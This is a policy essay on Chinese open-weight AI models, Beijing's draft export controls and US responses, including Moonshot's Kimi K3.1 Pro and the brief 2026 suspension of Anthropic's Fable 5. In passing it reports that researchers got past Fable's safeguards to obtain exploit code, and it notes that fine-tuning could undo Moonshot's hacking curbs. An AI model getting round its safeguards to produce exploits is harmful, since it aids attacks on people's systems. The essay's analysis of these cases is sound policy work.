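Analysts most often point to scarce computing power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. Liang was talking about resources, while Raschka's three-month lag refers to test scores, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. Luong cites estimates that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate for China was as high as $98 billion.

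A company with few chips may train an excellent model but be unable to serve everyone who wants to use it. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its servers, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own machines. Outside developers can also improve a published model at no cost to its maker.

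A developer that releases its weights may lose paying customers to other hosts. Li of Z.ai thinks the fame from an open release brings in enough paying customers to make up for this. Moonshot also gives itself a head start. It began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so for nearly two weeks anyone who wanted the model had to go through Moonshot.

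Li also mentioned foreign distrust. He said Z.ai could not enter the American market with a closed model because "people just don't accept your API", meaning the hosted service through which customers' software reaches the model. An American company that runs the weights on its own servers doesn't have to send its data to China. This motive reverses premise 1. Foreign customers presumably distrust Chinese services partly because the Chinese state has so much power over Chinese companies. If so, a closed political system gives its companies a reason to publish weights, one that companies from more trusted countries don't have.

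Cheung and Wang think open weights help China's chipmakers too. Liang told the investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. When a popular model is public, Huawei and its competitors can tune their hardware and software to it directly, and users have less reason to insist on Nvidia. This explains public release less well than the other reasons do, because DeepSeek could give its weights to Huawei privately.

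Influence in developing countries is more clearly a motive for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Cheung and Wang compare it to the development bank that China set up a decade earlier, with access to models instead of loans. They quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards and rules too. Zhang may be too optimistic, because a programmer in Nairobi who downloads Qwen doesn't have to adopt any Chinese rule and can retrain the model if she dislikes its answers.

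The Chinese state has also encouraged openness directly. The five-year plan that began in 2021 promoted open-source software, several local governments have funded open AI projects, and Xi Jinping called for more open-source development at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Officials also have domestic reasons to favor open-weight models, since ministries, banks and the army can run them offline on secret data and no supplier can cut off their access.

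State encouragement doesn't explain the timing, however. It had been official policy for years when Baidu, Moonshot and Z.ai shifted toward open releases in 2025. Their shift came just after the success of R1. Government support may have mattered mainly because it assured companies that an open release would not get them into trouble. Officials could withdraw that assurance, and they have begun to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

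### Did American export controls make China more open?

If scarce computing power encourages openness, American restrictions on chip sales may have helped to produce the Chinese models that now worry the American government. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this on GitHub, where programmers share code. It compared the number of forks, which are copies that programmers make of someone else's project to use or change it, in the weeks before and after four American policy decisions: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised chipmaking in the United States, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

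After these events, projects related to language models gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week each from developers whom the study counts as Chinese, and 0.012 from those it counts as American. The difference was greatest around the export controls. Jin and colleagues also compared projects unrelated to language models, to check whether Chinese activity had simply risen across the board. The controls of October 2022, for example, came at the end of a national holiday in China, and activity of every kind would have picked up afterwards. The two averages above cover only language-model projects and are not corrected for any such general rise.

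The study's main weakness is that it uses only the time of day to tell Chinese developers from American ones. It counts a fork as Chinese if it happened in the first 18 hours of the day and as American if it happened in the last six. If the times are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. Worldwide growth of interest in language models would then be counted as mostly Chinese. The longer window probably can't produce a twelvefold difference by itself, but it makes the size of the effect unreliable.

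Other events could also have caused some of the increase. DeepSeek released V3, the first Chinese model to overtake the best American open models on a popular leaderboard, in the same month as the December 2024 controls. Developers in China may have copied more code that month out of excitement about V3. Forking code is also different from publishing a model, and many American companies copy a great deal of open software while keeping their own weights secret.

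Jin and colleagues describe their results as consistent with a response to American policy but don't claim to have proved one, which seems fair. The study supports the conclusion that interest in open tools rose around the time of the controls, probably more in China than in the United States. Fork counts can't show whether Moonshot would have published Kimi K3 if it could buy all the chips it wanted.

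### Seven countries compared

Two countries are too few to draw a conclusion about political systems. The table adds five more, each classified as open or closed by the definitions given earlier.

| Country | Political system | Release practice |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Open | OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed; Amazon, Nvidia and Meta publish weights |
| France | Open | Mistral AI led the field early on and still publishes models |
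| Switzerland | Open | A public consortium published a national model with its training data and code |
| Singapore | Mixed: multiparty elections, but V-Dem rates it an autocracy | The national AI programme built on Alibaba's Qwen |
| Russia | Closed in practice, though multiparty elections take place | Sber and Yandex have published the weights of some models |
| China | Closed | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba publish their flagships; ByteDance does not |
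| United Arab Emirates | Closed | Research institutes in Abu Dhabi publish the Falcon and K2 models |

Companies or institutes publish weights under every kind of government in the table, which refutes premise 1 as a general rule. The quality of the models doesn't follow the political system either. According to Interconnects, GLM-5.3 scored 48.6 on a general capability index, while K2-Horizon, released the same day by an Abu Dhabi institute, scored 37.8. Neither Sber nor Yandex appears in Lambert and Brand's regional comparison.

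Political freedom doesn't guarantee a large supply of open models either. The European share of new derivatives fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026. British developers accounted for 2.7% of downloads of popular new models in 2025, and German developers for 2.4%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Developers in these countries can publish what they like, but few have the money and chips to train a model that many people want.

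### Market position, chips or regime?

We can learn more by comparing companies within one country than by comparing countries. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, operates under the same government as DeepSeek and faces the same American export controls, yet it keeps its main Doubao models closed. It does publish smaller models. In late 2025, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a video-captioning tool that ByteDance had built on Qwen.

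Alibaba published most of the Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access to it. In January 2026, Chinese media reported that the company's engineers wanted to publish everything, while its managers cared more about income from the hosted service. Alibaba published a Max model seven months later, although China's political system had not changed.

A company's position in the market explains these choices better. A company that earns its money by selling access to the best model has a lot to lose by giving that model away. One that is catching up has less to lose and can gain attention, users and free improvements. Companies that sell chips, like Nvidia, or rent out servers, like Amazon and Alibaba, may also profit from a free model, because people need chips and servers to run it. This explanation fits Mistral and Meta in their early years, DeepSeek and Z.ai in 2025, and OpenAI,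 which published gpt-oss but keeps its strongest models closed. It also fits ByteDance reasonably well, since its apps already have a huge audience.

Access to chips explains less, since Nvidia and Amazon have plenty and publish weights, while ByteDance is subject to export controls and keeps its best models closed. A chip shortage may still influence a small company like Moonshot, which ran out of servers within days, more than a rich one that can afford to serve its own users.

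This is weak evidence, because nearly all the strong open-weight models come from about a dozen companies in two countries, and those companies copy each other. Z.ai started releasing its weights because DeepSeek had done well, so the two are not independent cases. The countries in the table are also far from a random sample. Most closed autocracies have no company that could train a competitive model, so their governments have never had to decide whether to allow the release of one. Finally, market position is a flexible enough explanation to fit almost any company after the fact.

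The commercial explanation predicts that companies will stop publishing their best models as they approach the lead, and this could soon be tested. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a widely used index when it appeared in October 2026, ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Its developer, Moonshot, published the weights anyway. If Moonshot overtakes its American competitors and still publishes the weights of its best model, the commercial explanation will look much weaker.

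## Can Beijing hold back Chinese models, and does it want to?

The Chinese government could make premise 1 true of China by ordering its companies to keep their weights private, but so far it has let them publish. Predictions about Chinese open-weight models often confuse the government's power to stop releases with a decision to use that power.

Stanford's Graham Webster writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He may be assuming more deliberation than took place. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, in the summer of 2026 there was no published regulation on foreign access to advanced Chinese models, only reported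 meetings and one unofficial proposal. Perhaps officials let Kimi K3 through because they had not yet agreed on what to do about such models.

The power also has limits. Neither Beijing nor Moonshot can recall a published model. An employee could leak the files of an unpublished one, or a foreign buyer could acquire a company along with its technology. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report that officials, in meetings with AI companies, raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Since October 2026, companies have also had to register with the Commerce Ministry before ownership or control of certain technologies passes to a foreign entity.

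### What Xi said, and what the ministry was discussing

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping called for more open-source development but also for control. He offered four views on international AI development. The first, on openness and innovation, included the line that many foreign readers noticed, "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control.

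Webster thinks some observers misread the line about open source as proof that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government AI plan, drafted before large language models existed. Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and China's main regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving them equal emphasis. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment notes that the Chinese phrase for "loss of control" covers more than an AI system going rogue, though Webster thinks it would certainly include that.

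Webster concludes that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. The speech is compatible with almost any later policy, so it is poor evidence for either side. The ministries' actions since then are better evidence.

According to Gradient Flow, officials began closed-door talks in June 2026, before Xi praised open source, about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, open and closed. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, which included the state planning agency and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of July 21 that the ministry was also consulting chip companies. The consultations were still going on days after Xi's remarks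 and six days before Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3.

### Three tiers on paper

The unofficial proposal came from a roundtable that the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held in May. Chen Bing, a law scholar at Nankai University, suggested sorting open-source AI technology into three tiers, as Cheung and Wang describe:

- Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would only have to file information with a regulator.
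- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would come under real export controls.
- Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only within a strictly controlled group.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would cover any model that could help someone find flaws in computer systems or work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons. Read literally, this rule would cover much of what Chinese companies publish today, because most models that write good code can find some flaws in software.

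None of this was law. Even the "Model Law on Artificial Intelligence", which foreign commentators sometimes treat as a government bill, is an independent draft by academics. But the idea spread beyond academia, and by late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience. The same account later became the main source on how the government was applying its first rules.

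### Announcement No. 48

The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued those rules on October 16, 2026, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). The announcement proposes new export controls, which do not yet apply, and imposes a duty to register, which took effect the same day.

The proposal would revise a catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies are prohibited from exporting or may export only with a licence. The ministries want to add 40 technologies from AI, biomedicine and solar power, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted to licensed export. The public had until November 15 to comment.

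The registration duty covers the same technologies and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry names. It must report the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and approximate price. The duty also applies to exports that were under way on October 16. In an interview carried in full by ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

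Registering appears to mean only telling the ministry about an export, and the announcement mentions no power to refuse. But according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026), Yuyuan Tantian reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". If companies obtain rights by registering, the ministry can presumably also withhold them. The two companies did not immediately reply to Reuters, so the claim rests on Yuyuan Tantian, an account with ties to the state, which had an interest in calming foreign customers. If the report is right, both companies finished within six days of the announcement, which leaves little time for a serious safety review.

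The comment period ended on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. That would not be unusual, since they proposed an earlier revision covering gallium extraction and battery materials in January 2025 and adopted it that July. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes how that consultation led to export restrictions, which the ministry enforced. On a similar timetable, the AI catalogue would be adopted in the spring of 2027, and companies would have to keep registering until then.

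### Which models the catalogue would cover

The draft sorts large models partly by their training data. It would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", which *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, describes as key sensitive national data. It would restrict exports of models trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would also restrict exports of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) above a certain level of performance, and prohibit exports of agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

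For other large models there are three thresholds, which Stan takes from the Yuyuan Tantian post. A model falls under the controls if it meets any one of them:

- Its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has more than 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights.
- Its capability ranks in the global top ten.

Each threshold covers models that the others can miss. The largest Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only a fraction of the weights are active for any one token. This saves so much computation that a model can stay under the first threshold while far exceeding the second. A developer could avoid the second by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights, but a good model of that size might rank in the top ten.

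DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) predicts that the proposal will give Chinese companies more clearly defined restrictions. The first two thresholds do this, but the third, a place in the top ten, depends on which ranking officials use and on whether several versions of one model take up several places. A Chinese model could also leave the top ten because American companies had released better ones, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal. The third threshold therefore suits guarding a technological lead much better than preventing misuse. So does the spokesperson's promise to drop technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, as does the comment of Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who told Global Times that the catalogue helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge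 technology.

The draft addresses safety mostly in its items on hacking. It would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. The spokesperson warned that "non-state actors" could use such tools against critical infrastructure, and said one aim was to keep AI under human control. The draft would also prohibit exports of some technology for handling disease-causing microbes, but it classifies that technology as biomedicine, so the ban would not obviously apply to a general-purpose model that can answer detailed questions about viruses.

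### Selling a copy and giving it away

The ministry's basic test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Hosted access sends only the model's answers abroad, so the spokesperson said the controls do not cover it, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. Installing the model on machines abroad is different because the files then leave the company's control.

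By that logic, publishing the weights worldwide should be the most tightly controlled kind of transfer, but the draft would make it one of the easiest.

| How people abroad get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted service, app or website | No export control |
| Light version that runs on a local device | No export control |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export control, with an automatic licence available |
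| Installation on other machines abroad | Export control, with no general promise of an automatic licence |
| Open-source release | Automatic licence, in most cases as soon as the company reports the release |
| Technology already public through open-source release or published papers | No export control |

Suppose Alibaba wants to install an unpublished model of 2.5 trillion weights at a bank in Jakarta. It could need an ordinary export licence to supply the weights to this one customer under a contract. But an automatic licence would be available if it instead published the weights on Hugging Face, where anyone, including the bank, could download them. Once the weights were public, the catalogue would presumably no longer cover the technology, and Alibaba could install the model in Jakarta without a licence.

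This makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to keep dangerous models from criminals. The government can protect secret technology from foreign competitors while encouraging companies to publish what they no longer want to keep secret. The policy also gives the ministry a record of who is sending what abroad, and a way to grant favours. The spokesperson promised extra help with exports to members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

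The draft thus restricts publication much less than Chen's scheme, which would have required a security assessment of frontier models before release. The spokesperson did not mention such an assessment for open-source releases and said the government aims to encourage openness. The prohibited class is probably an exception, because an automatic licence can hardly apply to something that no company may export. But models fall into that class mainly because of sensitive training data, so a dangerous model trained on ordinary web pages could fall outside it.

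Export controls cannot reach files that people abroad already have, so there is a practical reason to exclude public technology, even though the exclusion may look like a loophole. The one awkward case is a new model that a company builds from a published one.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a test

Moonshot provided that case about a week after the announcement. It introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the company had put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to run. At the time, the comment period was still open and the registration duty was in force.

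K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, well over the second threshold. It should also meet the third, since only one closed model beat it on a widely used index when it appeared. The first threshold, 10^26 operations of training compute, is harder to judge. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight per token. TechNode puts the number of active weights at about 104 billion, so each token takes roughly 6.2 × 10^11 operations, and Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Developers of large models usually report tens of trillions at most. The rule is a poor guide to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and which Moonshot used heavily. Still, the model may well fall below the compute threshold, which shows why the ministries wanted the other two.

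Moonshot probably should have registered Kimi K3.1 Pro, because publishing weights under a licence that people abroad can use looks like licensing technology for use abroad, which is on the ministry's list. The form includes a question about who will receive the technology, which doesn't suit a public download, but DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly registered for open-source release anyway. Moonshot would have a weak argument if it replied that the technology was already public. The weights of Kimi K3 had been on Hugging Face since July, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, meaning the training that follows the initial round of text prediction. But the new weights contain skills that K3 lacked, and those weights were not public until Moonshot released them.

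It is unclear from public reports whether Moonshot registered. It had time to, since the other two companies reportedly finished quickly. It may also have decided that the duty did not apply, since the ministry leaves the initial judgement to companies. Less than three weeks after the Chinese government announced controls on models of that size, a Chinese company published the world's best open-weight model on an American platform. Moonshot had promised the weights by November 4 and released them by November 5, so any dealings with the ministry caused little delay. Huawei announced support for running the model on its own chips, which would be unlikely if officials disapproved of the release.

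That is good evidence that Beijing did not want to stop this release, but weaker evidence about the next one, because the final catalogue could still change how open-source releases are treated.

### The limits Moonshot set itself

Moonshot told reporters that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new Kimi model by removing cybersecurity data from the training text and related exercises from reinforcement learning, while leaving its ordinary programming ability intact. The company did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

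Moonshot tested K3.1 Pro on its own benchmark, in which a model must find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the curbs scored 90.5%. If the score is the share of tasks a model completes, the curbs doubled the failures but left the model able to do about four tasks out of five. K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor, so the strongest open-weight hacking tool that Moonshot offers got better with this release, though by less than it would have without the curbs.

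Another weakness is that Moonshot began filtering late. O'Brien and colleagues got their best results by filtering a model's training data from the very beginning. K3.1 Pro was built on K3, which had already been through its first round of training, so any hacking knowledge in K3 was there before Moonshot filtered the new data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also fine-tune the model on security material, which is much easier to find than data on biological weapons. Moonshot's two scores compare the versions as the company trained them, so they don't measure how long the curbs would last against such fine-tuning.

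Moonshot's stated aim is to limit marginal risk, which allows it to publish any model that is no better at hacking than the best existing one. But the AI models best at hacking are closed, and their providers monitor who uses them, so a less capable open-weight model could still give criminals something they did not have before. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody else maintains.

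It is unclear whether the government was behind the curbs. Moonshot announced them eight days after the ministries proposed to control AI hacking tools, but the company must have started work earlier, because filtering data and training a model of this size take much longer than that. It could have known about the proposal in advance, since the ministry's spokesperson said that officials had consulted leading companies before publishing the draft. It could equally have acted out of concern for its reputation, after Western governments had examined its previous model. Webster quotes a joint US and UK analysis that found that K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". The analysis also placed the top Chinese models well behind the top American ones in offensive hacking.

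### Why Beijing has let releases continue

Webster weighs the risks that might worry Chinese leaders against benefits such as influence abroad and attention for Chinese start-ups. The risk outsiders mention most often is that dissidents will use open models to get around censorship and organise a revolt. Webster thinks this is unlikely to trigger a clampdown. Officials already verify identities and watch the platforms anyone would need to reach a large audience, and he thinks they are probably right to feel secure.

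Webster takes hacking more seriously. A Chinese model might help criminals or a hostile state attack Chinese systems, or might cause a disaster elsewhere for which the world blamed China, as many people did over Covid. But China's networks were already vulnerable to states like the US, which have strong models of their own. A release makes a difference only to an attacker who has the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and lacks only a better model. Webster isn't sure that such attackers exist. An engineer at Z.ai similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people could run the largest models at a scale that threatened Chinese security, and that the one country that could, the United States, has better models.

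This reasoning works better for espionage than for ordinary crime. A gang that extorts money from hospitals can do a lot of damage without threatening national security, and it can rent computing power by the hour. It may also prefer foreign victims. A government that asks only whether a release endangers its own country will permit some releases that endanger people elsewhere. Webster's account suggests that Beijing may weigh releases this way, restrained mainly by concern for its reputation.

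Webster expects that a demonstration of the biological weapons risk, preferably in a laboratory, could alarm China's leaders enough to produce new controls. He adds that they might then require safer training data or stronger refusals but let releases continue. Once the weights were public, only the safer training data would be much of an obstacle to misuse.

Finally, Chinese experts have told Webster that if advanced models turn out to be unexpectedly dangerous, American companies will probably find out first. Officials in Beijing can watch what happens and block the next Chinese release if they need to. This seems to me the most important of his reasons and the one most likely to stop being true. Webster relies on a Silicon Valley consensus that the best open Chinese models trail American ones by about six months. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came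 out. With a gap that short, a Chinese company can easily release its model before anyone has understood an accident with a two-month-old American one. If a Chinese company takes the lead, officials will no longer get early warning from American models.

### Forecasts of a clampdown

Other analysts think Beijing will eventually stop allowing the open release of the most capable models. Shen (2026), a reporter at the *South China Morning Post*, interviewed several in July, just after Z.ai's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to reach the top three on leading benchmarks. They compared Chinese models with Claude Mythos, a closed model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and at first gave access only to selected organisations. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that as open-weight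 models approach Mythos's level of risk, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and judge them too dangerous to release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release of a model as capable as Kimi K3.

Webster and Witzke disagree less than they seem to, since both expect Beijing to act if the danger becomes great enough. Witzke focuses on how capable the model is, while Webster thinks officials will also consider who could use it, what they could do with it and whether something short of a ban would help. Webster also questions why Western observers find the open releases so puzzling. They expected Chinese leaders to see a threat and respond with control, which did not happen. One of Webster's professors used to compare waiting for China to democratise as it grew richer to waiting for Godot, and Webster suspects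 that waiting for a clampdown may be similar.

The October draft partly supports both sides. It shows that officials share Witzke's concern about hacking and have started to build a legal basis for control. But they proposed to let open-source release go ahead without a security review, though they could have required one. As Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues, Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but it is not doing so. Companies abroad that build on Chinese models have reason to worry even if no ban ever comes, because the government could tighten a catalogue entry much faster than they could replace a model.

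A serious attack on Chinese systems using a Chinese open-weight model seems the event most likely to change Beijing's mind quickly. Steadily rising benchmark scores have not been enough so far. Webster adds that even a major incident might lead officials to stop only the most advanced releases. Companies could also hold back their best models before the government acts. If Moonshot or Alibaba decides that its best model is worth more as a hosted service, the supply of top Chinese weights will shrink without any government order, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the decision was the company's or the state's.

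A Chinese ban would help people in other countries less than they might hope. Kimi K3.1 Pro and earlier models would remain in circulation. In early December, Amazon's Ergo was about three months behind K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index, so a ban would at first set the best new open-weight models back by roughly that much. Without Chinese competitors, American companies might then publish less as well, or they might take over the market.

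An export ban would not mainly protect China either. It would stop a developer in Shanghai from sending weights to Berlin, but it would not by itself stop the developer from sharing them with companies at home, where a hacker could also get them. As long as the weights stayed in China, people in Berlin would be safer from that model than people in Shanghai, the opposite of what the exposure argument predicts.

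## What can democracies do about published weights?

An American or German official who worries about Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot give orders to Moonshot. Premise 5 of the exposure argument is that open governments cannot protect themselves at all. Some people who believe this think the law stops democracies from restricting publication, while others think restrictions would achieve little because the best open-weight models come from abroad and nobody can recall the copies. The legal worry is weaker than it looks, at least in the United States, where the government took a leading closed model offline worldwide in a single evening in June 2026. The practical worry is stronger, but it applies to closed governments too.

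### How US export law treats published weights

The United States restricts exports of sensitive technology through the Export Administration Regulations, which let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a company to get a licence before it sends a listed item abroad. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts most unclassified software and technology once someone makes it available to the public with no limits on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. A company might therefore need a licence to send a file to one customer in Dubai, but not to post the same file publicly. China's draft controls contain a similar oddity.

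The exemption for published material has two exceptions: some encryption software, and files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool could use directly to make a gun. The gun files are a useful precedent for weights because they are also digital files that do nothing until a machine runs them, and officials decided that publication should not exempt them. BIS could try to write a similar exception for the weights of very capable models, so the exemption is a policy choice as well as a legal tradition.

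In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration chose to keep the exemption for published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), which added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the export control list. A company would have needed a licence to send them to any other country. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, BIS would normally have approved exports to a group of favoured countries and refused them everywhere else. The rule did not cover published open-weight models because the export regulations do not apply to published software.

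The Commerce Department also had a policy reason for the exemption. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the department's judgement that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh" the risks. The essay calls this a paradox because the government was trying to slow China's AI development while leaving most open models uncontrolled. The exemption made more sense when the best open models were well behind the closed ones, because a foreign state could not get the strongest models by downloading them. By Raschka's measure, the lag had shrunk to about three months by December 2026, so the department's judgement is now harder to rely on.

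The rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS began to rescind it, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). This changed nothing for open weights, which the rule had not covered, but the government gave up its only standing control on exporting closed weights and had to improvise a year later.

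### How Washington switched off a closed model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners in cyber defence. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for everyone in order to comply. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which it posted on June 30, adds that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein says in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this was the first time the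 government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, called the danger grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It later reported that Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot, had identified the same flaws and reproduced the exploit. Anthropic ran this test in its own defence, but if the result is right, the order cut off one source of help in finding and exploiting such flaws and left a Chinese one available.

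The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it had promised officials earlier access to future models for testing. Users got Fable back the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. In the commentary *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while people can get similar capabilities elsewhere. That may partly explain the reversal, but the government had also obtained the fix it wanted.

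The order's legal basis was doubtful. BIS used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public notice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. Users of a hosted model also receive only its answers, not its weights. BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access. A lawsuit challenging the order followed on June 23.

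Export law covers unpublished weights much more clearly than hosted access. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" because they are the technology itself, and a licence requirement could keep a company from sending a copy abroad. Even so, one letter was enough to stop hosted access for everyone. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on June 9, the same letter would have arrived after three days of downloads.

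So a democracy can restrict a model very quickly when a company hosts it. The government moved this fast partly by skipping procedures that are supposed to bind an open political system. It gave Anthropic no detailed reasons and held no hearing, and it acted against a company it was already fighting in court. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would be slower, but it would be easier to defend in court and give companies less reason to suspect a political motive.

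### Would a ban on publication violate free speech?

Any American ban on publishing weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A licensing requirement would be especially vulnerable, because courts distrust rules that make people ask the government's permission before they speak.

The best-known precedent concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle, but the State Department refused permission for both the source code and a paper describing it. An essay in Lawfare recounts that Bernstein sued and won in a district court, which held that the code, like the paper, was speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before a final ruling, so the case did not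 settle the law for the whole country.

The same essay argues that this does not create a right to publish weights. Programmers can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody learns much by reading 2.8 trillion numbers. Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and therefore "pure speech", which the government could restrict only under strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* falls in between. It argues that a chatbot's answers are not well understood as messages from one person to another, though some laws about weights could still violate the First Amendment.

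The middle position seems the most plausible. Publishing a model communicates something to the researchers who study it, and courts can protect that communication while still allowing rules about what the file does when someone runs it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at the program's function. A rule against publishing models that testing shows can help with biological weapons would resemble that order. A ban on all open weights, or on Chinese models for the political opinions in their answers, would be harder to defend.

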